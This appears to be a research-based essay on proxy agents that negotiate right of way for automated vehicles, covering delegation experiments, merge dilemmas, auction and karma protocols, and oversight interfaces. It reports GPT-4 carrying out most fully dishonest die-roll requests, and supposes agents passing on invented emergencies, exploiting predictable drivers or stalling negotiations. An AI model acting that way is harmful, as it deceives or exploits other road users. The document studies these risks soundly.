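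The design of the dial may explain part of the 15%. Only one of its seven settings asks for full accuracy, so someone turning it at random would look dishonest six times out of seven. But random turning would put only a sixth of the dishonest participants at the profit end, the most dishonest setting, and between a third and a half of them chose it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

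Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rule-setting, and participants did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from human agents. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while people paid to follow instructions carried out 42%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy, but it did not always work. The language models in these tests are now several generations old, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

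A chauffeur can refuse when a passenger asks him to cut people off, much as many of the human agents did. A proxy agent needs hard constraints to block such requests. These constraints can rule out illegal or dangerous maneuvers, but they still allow many kinds of legal but inconsiderate driving, such as never letting anyone merge.

### Why delegation can work in both directions

People who act in person face temptation, such as cool air on a hot day, and the discomfort of doing something wrong, such as entering a 6 after rolling a 2. Delegation weakens both. It made people more cooperative in the air-conditioning game, mainly by removing a temptation, and less honest in the die-roll task, mainly by removing the discomfort.

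Delegation also had little room to improve the die-roll result, because 95% of participants were already honest when they reported in person. It had more room in the collective-risk game, where a third of the human groups failed. Players in that game also had a selfish reason to help the group, because they would probably lose their own money if it missed the target, whereas participants in the die-roll task risked nothing by cheating.

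The interface features that seem to matter most are whether people decide early and how explicitly they have to say what the machine should do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that in an earlier study by de Melo's team, participants became fairer when they simply stated before a game what they would do in each situation. Nobody told them that they were programming a machine, so deciding early may help even without a machine. The die-roll experiments directly varied how explicitly people had to instruct the machine.

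Users set a limit such as "keep at least 4 seconds from pedestrians" early and explicitly. Jansen's calibration drive is closer to training by example. A driving profile such as Tesla's Hurry resembles the dial, because users can ask to arrive sooner without saying who should wait for them. In the experiments, choosing early made people more cooperative, and vague instructions made them less honest. Choosing a profile is both early and vague, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger in a car. A designer could make the profile less vague by describing its consequences, for example "saves you about two minutes and makes about five other drivers brake", and then test whether fewer people choose it.

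Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several experiments on negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people are when they negotiate directly. This is another reason for caution, because a proxy agent at a merge would also be negotiating.

### Giving way when nobody can crash

All of these tasks leave out competition for road space. De Melo's participants imagined being in cars, but they only chose whether to use the air conditioning. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied something much closer to a traffic conflict in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Each of their 300 participants controlled a small robotic car over the internet and drove it toward a partner's car on a single-lane road. Faster arrival earned a larger bonus, up to $1.50 per round. A driver could give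 way by leaving the road, but this cut the car's speed by 75%.

Each pair played ten rounds. With manual driving, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. This rose to 48.6% when the cars braked automatically in front of an obstacle, perhaps because the stop gave drivers time to reconsider. It fell to 4.7% when the cars automatically steered out of the way at the last moment, because drivers usually kept going straight until both cars swerved.

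Some pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". Messaging raised turn-taking from 5.3% to 24.7% of rounds with manual driving and from 7.3% to 32.0% with automatic braking. With automatic steering, drivers rarely sent messages and never took turns. Reciprocity remained impaired even after the researchers switched the steering assistance off. In a later experiment, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that realistic surroundings encouraged reciprocity, but automatic steering more than canceled the benefit (*Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*).

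This is because automatic steering changes the payoffs. When two drivers steer for themselves and both refuse to yield, they crash and earn nothing, so each has a reason to yield if the other won't. Automatic steering reduces that loss to a little time, so refusing to yield is never worse than yielding.

These participants kept driving, with an assistance system that treated everyone alike, and did not set a policy in advance. The experiments therefore did not test Jansen's proposal.

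| Experiments | Task | Competed for road space | Set a policy in advance | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Melo and colleagues | Air conditioning in a stopped car | No | Yes | More cooperation |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Payments into a common account | No | Yes | More groups reached the target, but few groups took part |
| Köbis and colleagues | Reporting die rolls | No | Yes | Less honesty |
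| Shirado and colleagues | Driving robotic cars head-on | Yes | No | Less giving way with automatic steering, more with automatic braking |

### Why each user gains from an assertive setting

Suppose two users each choose a setting for their proxy agent before their vehicles meet at a merge. A considerate agent makes room, while an assertive one takes any gap the safety rules allow. The payoffs below are illustrative and combine time and comfort. User A's payoff is listed first.

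| | B considerate | B assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **A considerate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A assertive** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is considerate, A gets 4 by being assertive and 3 by being considerate. If B is assertive, A gets 2 by being assertive and 1 by being considerate. A therefore gains one point from the assertive setting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. When both follow this reasoning, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both were considerate.

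The hard constraints help create this dilemma. If two assertive vehicles would crash and get 0 each, A would do better to yield to an assertive B and get 1. A safety system that prevents the crash raises A's payoff from 0 to 2 if both are assertive, so A no longer has a reason to yield. Automatic steering had the same effect on the drivers in Shirado's study. A safe proxy agent will therefore not necessarily be considerate.

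The same logic applies to a whole city. If a share p of the vehicles is considerate and they meet at random, the average payoffs are:

considerate user = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

assertive user = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

When 90% of vehicles are considerate, their users get 2.8 and users of assertive vehicles get 3.8. The considerate users can see that they would get more by switching. If they all switch, everyone gets 2, which is less than the considerate users had before.

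Repeated encounters could make people less assertive. Suppose that after A merges assertively once, B would be assertive toward A from then on. A would gain one point now and lose one in every later encounter, so being considerate would benefit A only if A expected to meet B at least once more on average. Neighbors might expect to meet again, but most strangers on a highway do not.

Concern for others can also change the result. Each time a user switches to the assertive setting, that user gains one point and the other user loses two. Anyone who cares about other users' losses at least half as much as their own gains will stay considerate. De Melo's results give some hope that more people would meet this threshold when they decide in advance, but Köbis's results suggest that a vague setting could hide the other user's loss from them. Designers could also make assertive users pay those who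 give way.

The payoffs are open to dispute, because two considerate vehicles get 3 each only if they do not both stop and wait for each other. If politeness causes such standoffs, traffic could move more slowly in a city of very considerate vehicles than in one with some assertive ones.

### Who should choose the setting

Philosophers and lawyers have debated personal settings mainly for crashes in which someone will die whatever the car does. Jason Millar argued in 2014 that users should have a say in such decisions. He compared designers who decide for them with doctors who treat patients without consent. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" that lets passengers choose how much weight the car gives to their own lives and to those of others.

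Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea in 2014, partly because users would be choosing in advance whom the car should put at risk. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argued that personal settings would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which people protect themselves at others' expense and all end up less safe. Their argument also applies to the merge. If they are right, a mandatory setting for everyone would benefit even the users whose choice it removes, which weakens Millar's charge of paternalism.

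*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) gives evidence from six online surveys of Americans that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather buy cars that protect them. In one survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when respondents imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

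A common rule would solve the dilemma only if people accepted it, and on average respondents opposed one. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They add that these attitudes were recorded early in the public debate and may change. The surveys also asked about hypothetical purchases, which are a poor guide to what people actually buy.

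This objection to common settings is much weaker for everyday assertiveness. A common rule for merging would delay a user by a few seconds, not cause their death, so it should put off fewer buyers. The case for autonomy is also weaker when a choice mostly affects other people. A user who picks a smaller gap at a merge makes the driver behind brake, and that driver has not agreed to it.

Differing needs are a better argument for personal settings. A passenger with a back injury may need gentle braking, and an anxious one may want more distance to the car ahead. These settings can slow the traffic behind, but they impose less on others than forcing a way into a gap. It therefore makes sense to let users choose comfort settings freely but set a common limit on how much space or time their vehicles may take from others. Users with a real need to hurry are harder to accommodate, because impatient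 users can select the same setting.

A common limit would have to bind all manufacturers. If one manufacturer made its vehicles considerate while its competitors' vehicles were assertive, its customers would get a payoff of 1 at every merge with a competitor's vehicle, and the competitor's customers would get 4. To find out whether users would support the limit, researchers would have to ask them how all vehicles should merge, not just their own. With the payoffs above, a self-interested user would choose the assertive setting if asked only about their own vehicle, but the considerate setting if asked about all vehicles.

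## How proxy agents settle conflicts in traffic

Two proxy agents that only act on their users' settings may both push forward at a merge, or both wait. If they exchange messages first, they can agree on who goes, and one can offer the other something for waiting. Jansen doesn't specify a protocol, but engineers have been designing ways for vehicles to share road space since the 2000s, mostly for intersections. In these designs, vehicles book slots, bid money, spend priority credits or propose maneuvers to each other. Few of the designers aimed to represent individual users, and some of the protocols don't allow it.

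### Booking a slot

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replaced the traffic light with software called an intersection manager, which takes reservations much as a hotel does:

1. The approaching vehicle sends a request with its arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the vehicle's path across them.
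3. If another vehicle has already booked one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it books the tiles and sends a confirmation.
4. A vehicle without a confirmation may not enter. It slows down and asks again.

In a simulated intersection with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 90 km/h, vehicles lost an average of 0.35 seconds even in heavy traffic, far less than at simulated traffic lights. Vehicles save time because they can cross from all sides at once, through gaps too narrow for human drivers.

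If two vehicles want the same tiles, the one that requested them first gets them. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) points out that this rule needs very little information. But vehicles further back in a queue kept booking tiles that the front vehicle needed, so none of them could move. Dresner and Stone corrected this by having the manager reject requests from further back until the front vehicle has its slot.

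The request does not include the trip's urgency. The agent can't use it to ask for a comfortable crossing either, because the manager decides how the vehicle accelerates inside the intersection. The manager first tries a crossing at the vehicle's full acceleration, and tries a constant speed only if that doesn't fit. An agent whose user has a back injury could get a gentler crossing only by understating how hard the vehicle can accelerate. *LIDSA* (2026) criticizes reservation systems for ignoring intent and priority, and proposes an arbiter that considers both when assigning right of way, while fixed rules still check that the result is safe.

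### Bidding money

Suppose vehicles A and B need the same tiles, and going first is worth 4 cents to A's user and 7 cents to B's. If A requested the tiles a moment earlier, a reservation system lets A go first, even though B's user has more to gain.

A second-price auction avoids this. Each agent sends one sealed bid, and the higher bidder goes first but pays the lower bid. If both bid what the slot is worth to them, 4 for A and 7 for B, then B goes first and pays 4, for a gain of 3. If A bids 8, A wins but pays 7 for something worth 4, and loses 3. B has no reason to bid less than 7, because a lower bid wouldn't reduce the price it pays and could lose it the slot. An honest bid is therefore the best choice for each agent, whatever the other one does.

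Without the payment, agents gain by exaggerating their urgency. If A announces 8, B announces 9, and before long every agent announces the highest number the protocol allows, so the numbers no longer indicate who is in a hurry.

Schepperle and Böhm (2008), in *Auction-Based Traffic Management*, had agents negotiate over how much each driver would value a shorter wait, so that the drivers would not be disturbed. Carlino, Boyles and Stone extended the idea to whole cities in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*. Their "wallet agent" bids for a user who has set a budget for the trip, which makes it one of the closest forerunners of Jansen's proxy. At each intersection, it bids the remaining money divided by the number of intersections still ahead. With 300 cents left and 20 intersections to go, it bids 15 cents.

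Ideally, the user would also state a deadline and a maximum price per minute saved. Carlino and colleagues did not build this, because an agent can't easily tell what getting through one intersection faster is worth. A vehicle that pays may only reach the next traffic jam sooner.

Queues complicate the auction further. In one of their examples, the first driver in a lane bids 30 cents and a driver further back adds 20, which beats another lane's total of 40. The two split the price of 40 in proportion to their bids and pay 24 and 16. The driver behind only moves forward in the queue for those 16 cents and has to bid again. That driver might do better to save the money and hope that others pay, so honest bidding is no longer obviously best. An earlier proof about honest bidding covered only one vehicle per approach. *GAMEOPT+* (2024) extends it to queues in which a low bidder can block a high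 bidder.

*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines an auction that gives priority according to drivers' attitudes to travel time. A harder problem with such auctions is that a bid also depends on how much money someone has. A's user may be late for a job interview and able to spare only 4 cents, while B's user is going shopping and hardly notices paying 7.

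Carlino and colleagues reduce the advantage of rich users with "system bids", which multiply the bids of certain vehicles, including those that have waited a long time. A rich user can still outbid the system. As an alternative, they suggest giving everyone a fixed number of credits per week or month. The credits would go to drivers rather than cars, since wealthy people could buy extra cars to get more credits.

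### Paying with later priority

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) describes a karma system, in which credits circulate between vehicles. Each vehicle has an account of credits, called karma, which it earns by giving way. When two vehicles meet, each can bid up to its balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other vehicle, unless this would lift the other account above a fixed maximum.

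When the agents bid with credits, A gives up later priority instead of money if it exaggerates. In this example, A and B each start with 9 credits, the maximum is 18, and they meet twice. B always bids what going first is worth to its user.

| | A bids honestly | A exaggerates at the first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting (worth 4 to A, 7 to B) | B bids 7 and goes first | A bids 8 and goes first |
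| Credits afterwards | A 16, B 2 | A 1, B 17 |
| Second meeting (worth 9 to A, 2 to B) | A bids 9 and goes first | A can bid only 1, so B goes first |
| Total value to A | 9 | 4 |
| Total value to B | 7 | 2 |

In a city, A's second meeting would probably be with a stranger, but A's karma account would still be empty. Unlike ordinary retaliation, karma thus gives users a reason to yield to people they will never meet again.

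Censi and colleagues calculated how self-interested agents would bid and found that the result came very close to what a central planner could achieve, as long as the agents gave reasonable weight to later trips. Their deliberately simple model assumes that vehicles meet in random pairs, that each meeting delays one of them by the same amount, and that a user is either in a hurry or indifferent.

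Karma is also harder to bid than money. A user knows roughly what 7 cents can buy, but credits are worth only the priority they will bring later. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) notes that this makes rational behavior difficult to predict. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) therefore proposes a strategy that adjusts its bids as it learns, and proves that it becomes optimal in the long run if the competing bids follow a stable pattern. A proxy agent could easily follow such a strategy, but it would still need information about which trips are urgent.

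People manage fairly well without an agent. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, had 400 online participants bid for an abstract resource in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired participants at random and showed each of them how many points winning was worth to them. In half the groups, winning was worth 5 points half of the time and 1 point otherwise. In the other groups, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. The winners' payments went back to the whole group in equal shares.

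Random allocation would give a participant 75 points on average. If the more urgent participant always won, the average would be 100 in the first kind of group and 112.5 in the second. Ninety percent of participants did better than under random allocation, and most of the rest had dropped out. Their main mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake. An agent could avoid this mistake, but the experiment included no agents and no traffic.

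Karma is fairer than money in one respect, because a rich user cannot outbid a poor one every morning. However, karma reflects how urgent a trip is only relative to the same user's other trips. A midwife who is always on call gets no more priority than someone who is in a hurry to get to the gym just as often. If users bid with money, the midwife's employer could pay for her to go first.

Robotaxis could also make priority depend on money again. If the credits belong to the vehicle, an operator could collect them by having vehicles on cheap rides give way, then spend them on passengers who pay for a faster trip. To prevent this, a city would have to attach the credits to people and record who is riding in which vehicle, which raises privacy problems.

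### Proposing and accepting maneuvers

Highways have no intersection manager to hold an auction, so vehicles have to deal with each other directly. SAE's standard J3216 distinguishes four classes of cooperation by what the messages do, and only one of them, agreement seeking, is negotiation. At a merge, a vehicle could report its position and speed (status sharing), announce that it is about to pull in (intent sharing), or ask another vehicle to make room and wait for an answer (agreement seeking). In the fourth class, called prescriptive, it has to follow an instruction, for example from a road operator.

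ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has worked on messages for coordinating maneuvers. In a design for such messages that Lehmann, Günther and Wolf published in 2018, every vehicle regularly broadcasts the path it plans to follow. If a better path conflicts with another vehicle's plan, the vehicle broadcasts that path too, as a request. For example, a car on a ramp might plan to slow down and merge behind a truck but request a path that merges ahead of it. If the truck can make room, it changes its planned path. Once the car receives the new path, it merges ahead of the truck.

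This design can represent users on both sides, because the car's agent chooses which path to request and the truck's agent chooses how much delay to accept. But the truck gets nothing in return for helping, and an agent that refuses every request saves time at every merge. The assertiveness dilemma therefore reappears unless the vehicles also use a credit system such as karma.

Vehicles can also manage an intersection among themselves. According to *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a peer-to-peer version of the reservation system needs no special roadside equipment and keeps many of the system's benefits in low to moderate traffic.

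### Negotiating in sentences

Fixed messages can express only what their designers anticipated. Since 2024, several groups have instead had vehicles communicate through language models. AgentsCoDriver (Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives each vehicle a model with a memory, a way to review its mistakes and a channel for messages. Cui, Stone and colleagues (2025) had simulated vehicles discuss each attempt afterwards, and the vehicles then cooperated better than they did with an untrained model.

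CoLMDriver (Liu and colleagues, 2025) links negotiation between vehicles to driving control. One module negotiates and revises its proposals based on what all the vehicles did before, while another turns the result into points for the vehicle to drive through. The two run in parallel, so the vehicle can keep driving while it negotiates. Liu and colleagues also built InterDrive, a benchmark with ten kinds of conflict in a driving simulator, and reported a success rate 11% higher than that of existing methods. Success on such a benchmark means that the vehicles complete their routes safely, but it doesn't show whether each user got a fair share of the priority.

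The time each message takes limits how much agents can negotiate. A vehicle that is 100 meters from a crossing at 50 km/h has 4.9 seconds before it must start braking gently. If each message takes three seconds, as in Stampf and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, one agent can make an offer but the other cannot answer in time. At half a second per message, they could exchange nine messages.

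Language also makes exaggeration easy. An agent could explain that its passenger will miss a train, a reason that fixed messages might not cover, but the other vehicle cannot check the claim. In the bakery experiment, the car was told about an invented emergency, and a proxy agent might pass such a story on to strangers. Dresner and Stone faced the same problem with ambulances. Their request includes a field that marks an emergency vehicle, and they suggest protecting it with a secret key so that ordinary cars cannot use it. A hospital could vouch for a patient in a similar way, but no one can confirm most of the reasons people hurry.

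The protocols therefore differ a great deal in what they convey about a user:

| Protocol | What decides the outcome | What it conveys about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The earlier compatible request | Almost nothing |
| Auction | The higher bid in money | Urgency, mixed with wealth |
| Karma | The higher bid in credits | Urgency compared with the user's other trips |
| Maneuver messages | Whether the other vehicle makes room | The preferred path and the willingness to help |
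| Natural language | What the agents agree on | Anything the user can put into words, true or false |

### Road users without an agent

None of these agreements binds the cyclist at Jansen's crossing, who has no agent and may not know that anyone has negotiated.

Dresner and Stone keep traffic lights for human drivers, and pedestrians and cyclists can press a button for a crossing signal. The intersection manager treats every tile that a driver with a green light could use as occupied, whether or not anyone is there. Automated vehicles can book the remaining tiles even when their own light is red. In the simulations, average delays fell as the share of human drivers shrank. Human drivers gained a little too, but automated vehicles waited less, and the difference grew as automated vehicles became more common. Dresner and Stone regard this difference as an incentive to switch, but people who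 cannot afford an automated vehicle would wait longer at the lights than those who can.

Where there are no lights, the agent has to infer what people will do. Suppose 70% of drivers at a certain merge let others in. Of these, 80% slow down early, compared with 10% of the drivers who will not yield. If the driver in the next lane slows down, the probability that this driver will yield rises from 70% to about 95%:

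0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

The vehicle can then start to merge, but it has to be able to abort, because one in twenty of the drivers who slow down does so for some other reason.

More advanced controllers also predict how people will react to the vehicle's own movements. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that researchers mostly test these controllers on simulated drivers, which rely on simple models known to misrepresent people. Tests with real people have been small. Researchers tested one of the most influential controllers with eight participants, who saw the road from above. In one of the most thorough studies, 24 participants encountered the controller three times each. Scarì and colleagues had people merge alongside a vehicle run by a well-known controller in a driving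 simulator, and compared this with encounters between two humans. They measured workload and perceived safety as well as successful merges, and concluded that such measures reveal important differences in what drivers experience.

These differences matter for proxy agents because a controller that can predict when a person will brake can also exploit that. If its user has set a high delay weight, the maneuver that scores best may be to pull in front of a driver who is certain to slow down. That driver has no agent to object or to collect karma as compensation for the delay.

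The vehicle can also signal what it is going to do, but a signal such as the light band in *eHMI for All* reaches everyone who can see it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that a "Walk" display is ambiguous when there are several pedestrians. At Jansen's crossing, the cyclist might also take it as an invitation. A signal that the vehicle is stopping seems safer, because it describes only the vehicle and leaves the decision to the people who see it.

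If the agent is still bargaining for the right to go first when the vehicle signals that it will stop, the vehicle may have to take the signal back. The agent should therefore treat the signal as binding and stop bargaining once the light is on.

### Vehicles that always give way

Lorente and colleagues attribute the caution of today's automated vehicles to their limited understanding of human situations. Other road users may learn to exploit this caution. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians have little reason to wait for a car they can rely on to stop. Today they wait partly because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to brake.

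Charles Fox and colleagues analyzed the same encounter in 2018 as a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will yield. A vehicle that is certain to yield always loses this game, and on a busy street it might hardly move. Human drivers could also exploit it. When Volvo planned a trial of self-driving cars in London in 2016, it intended to leave them unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them. A light band that identifies a vehicle as automated would make such bullying easier.

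The game-theoretic argument probably overstates the problem, since many people wait out of habit or courtesy. But in experiments by Shirado and colleagues, drivers rarely gave way once automatic steering prevented crashes, which supports part of the argument.

A proxy agent cannot restore the old balance by threatening to hit someone, but it can avoid yielding more than necessary. For example, it can move off promptly once the path is clear, or slow down rather than stop for a pedestrian who is still on the sidewalk and has no right of way. On some streets it may be simpler to install a signal that gives each side its turn.

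Other agents could be more systematic than pedestrians. An agent that has met thousands of vehicles could learn which manufacturer's cars yield and push only against those. It could also exploit an agent that reveals too much. If A announces that its user will accept a delay of up to eight seconds, B has an incentive to ask for all eight. A sealed second-price bid protects A from this in a single meeting, but B could still learn A's habits if it sees A's bids over many meetings. Karma helps more because B uses up credits each time it pushes, whichever agent it meets.

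### When no agreement comes in time

Wireless messages can get lost, so two agents can never be completely sure that they have agreed, no matter how many confirmations they exchange. If agent A accepts agent B's proposal, A cannot be sure that the acceptance arrived. B can confirm it, but then B cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

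Vehicles can tolerate uncertainty about whether a message arrived if every mistake leads to waiting. In Dresner and Stone's protocol, a vehicle acts as if it has no slot until it receives a confirmation. If the request or the answer is lost, the vehicle slows down and tries again, so it never enters without the manager's confirmation. If it has a slot but cannot arrive on time, it cancels. The same principle works between two proxies, where treating silence as consent would be dangerous. Suppose A agrees to let B go first and the message is lost. A waits because it agreed to, and B waits because it has received nothing. After a second or two, both can fall back on the ordinary priority rule.

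Each agent therefore needs a deadline, which is 4.9 seconds for the vehicle 100 meters from the crossing. If the agent has no agreement by then, it brakes as though it had to yield, and it continues only if the priority rule and its sensors both allow it to. Even with an agreement, a vehicle must not ignore its sensors, and the hard constraints still apply if, for example, a child runs into the road. Dresner and Stone's manager can also send all vehicles an emergency stop message when it detects a serious problem in the intersection.

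The fallback rule also affects the bargaining. If A has priority under that rule, A's agent can stall until the deadline and then go first without paying. An auction can discourage stalling by counting a missing bid as zero, but this would also penalize users whose radio has failed. Stalling is a greater risk when agents negotiate through conversation, because an agent can always ask another question.

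### Proxy bargaining or one rule for everyone

A single traffic rule, such as first come, first served, needs none of these mechanisms. If A and B are equally likely to arrive first, this rule gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 3.5, for a total of 5.5. The auction raises the total to 7 by always choosing B, but it leaves both users worse off than the rule does. A gets nothing, B gets 3 after paying, and whoever runs the auction gets the other 4.

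Proxy bargaining serves them better only if the payments come back to them. Consider a user who is in A's position half of the time and in B's the other half:

| Rule | Average value per conflict |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2.75 |
| Auction, operator keeps the payments | 1.50 |
| Auction, payments returned to all users equally | 3.50 |

With the payments returned, bargaining is worth 0.75 per conflict to each user. If both vehicles have to slow down to bargain, and each user loses more than 0.75 as a result, the coin toss is better again. It is also better if everyone is in an equal hurry, because finding out who should go first then has no benefit.

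Carlino and colleagues' simulations show how much bidding might add in a city. They simulated 30,000 drivers on maps of four US cities and gave each driver a budget between 0 and 500 cents. One version used a shared rule that needs no preferences: every driver had an equal vote, so the vehicle or light phase with the most drivers behind it went first. The table gives the average trip time in seconds.

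| City | First come, first served | Equal votes | Auction | Equal votes with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

In Seattle, the auction cut the average trip by 2,047 seconds, but equal votes alone achieved 87% of that reduction. If each city used the best version of each approach, the auction would beat equal votes by about 9% in Seattle, 8% in Austin and 1% or less in San Francisco and Baton Rouge. Carlino and colleagues ran only three trials per version and want more tests before drawing strong conclusions. They also assigned the budgets at random, so the simulations cannot show whether priority went to the people who needed it.

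In *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*, Levin and Boyles compared auctions with first come, first served on city networks. Their results suggested that the benefits of the auctions came from their randomness. If so, an intersection manager that drew lots could achieve the same improvement without asking users anything.

There is also a moral case for a shared rule. In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) proposes that machines in public spaces should try to cooperate first, and that each should choose the action it would want all of them to take. Cities could certify machines that do so. Loke concedes that others may take advantage of a cooperative machine if they do not cooperate too. Bidding would still be useful in the conflict between A and B, because both users would probably want the more urgent vehicle to go first, but they may exaggerate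 if simply asked how urgent their trips are.

A compromise would be to settle ordinary conflicts with one rule and give each person a small karma account for the exceptions. The agent would bid only when its user had marked a trip as urgent, so most vehicles would cross without negotiating. Users could still have the gentle braking they prefer, because that rarely needs anyone else's agreement. In Elokda and colleagues' experiment, bidding tended to work best when urgency was rare but high and participants had only two bids to choose from, although the evidence for this was weak.

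## What the user sees, is asked and can change

A proxy agent can settle a conflict in a second or two, and its user then sits in a vehicle that has slowed, stopped or pulled out without their involvement. Jansen therefore wants an oversight interface, meaning the displays, messages and controls that let the user follow, question and revise what the agent does. It needs at least five functions, which differ mainly in how much time they give the user.

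| Function | Example at Jansen's crossing | When it is useful | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an outcome | "Let the cyclist go first" | During the trip or later | Nothing changes |
| Explain it | "Braked early because you want a large gap near pedestrians" | While the user remembers the event | Nothing changes |
| Ask the user | "Wait here, or take the next street?" | Before the maneuver | The vehicle follows its default |
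| Accept a policy change | "Keep 3 seconds from pedestrians, not 4" | Before the next similar conflict | The old policy stays |
| Accept an override or stop | The user presses a stop button | At once | The vehicle drives on |

A message such as "Slowing for the cyclist" causes trouble when the user cannot tell whether it is a report or an invitation to object. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) separates what users need to know before an agent acts from what they need to know while it is acting. In its example, an agent plans a vacation by browsing, emailing hotels to negotiate prices and booking the result, and the user has to see its progress in time to step in. Emailing hotels leaves the user minutes or hours to step in, but a maneuver at a crossing leaves seconds. A message during the maneuver can therefore support little more than a request to stop, and users have to do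 most of their overseeing before or after it.

### Speaking at once, later or not at all

For *When2Talk*, researchers put 41 people in the passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. In one version, a recorded voice described every event as it began. In the other, selective version, the same voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. Each participant experienced six events with each version and rated each event on scales from 1 to 7.

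Compared with the version that always spoke, the selective version reduced perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 and raised the rating for appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09. Trust in the agent's decisions about when to speak was almost the same (4.95 and 4.96), and usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. The table gives the ratings for each event, listing the version that always spoke before the selective one.

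| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
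| Blocked drop-off | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Passengers found delayed messages more appropriate and less disruptive than immediate ones, with no significant loss of usefulness. Silence made the agent less useful in all three cases, and passengers found it more appropriate than speech only for the mild slowdown.

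Participants disagreed about what silence meant. Some considered it sensible restraint when they could see the event for themselves. Others wanted confirmation that the car had noticed, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A brief acknowledgment might satisfy both groups. *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yekta and Schöning, 2024), a review of in-vehicle interfaces, gives the example of a deer on the road. A light in the cabin shows that the vehicle has recognized the danger, and a tactile signal prepares passengers for the swerve. Short sounds also take less mental effort than speech. The vehicle could give the full explanation later, or only if the passenger asks.

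Prior trust in automated vehicles predicted which version people preferred. It correlated with the difference in appropriateness ratings at 0.79, which is very high for this kind of study. On a straight-line estimate from the published figures, passengers whose prior trust was below about 2.8 out of 7 would tend to prefer the agent that always spoke. If users choose how much they hear, those who trust the vehicle most will probably choose to hear the least, and they are also the most likely to miss a sign that they trust it too much.

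The participants were aged 19 to 30, and 31 of them were men. The researchers scripted the selective version before the study, so the study did not test an agent that decides for itself when to speak. Each combination of activity and importance had only one event, so the effect of an activity, such as watching a video, is hard to separate from the effect of the event, such as a blocked drop-off. When participants rated each version as a whole, they still found the selective one less disruptive, but its advantages in appropriateness, trust and satisfaction were not statistically significant. None of the messages concerned a user's preferences or a bargain with another agent.

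### What an explanation should contain

An explanation can describe what the vehicle is doing, why it is doing it, or both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Drivers who heard only the action, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also more negative feelings. A passenger does not drive, so hearing both might cause those feelings without improving safety.

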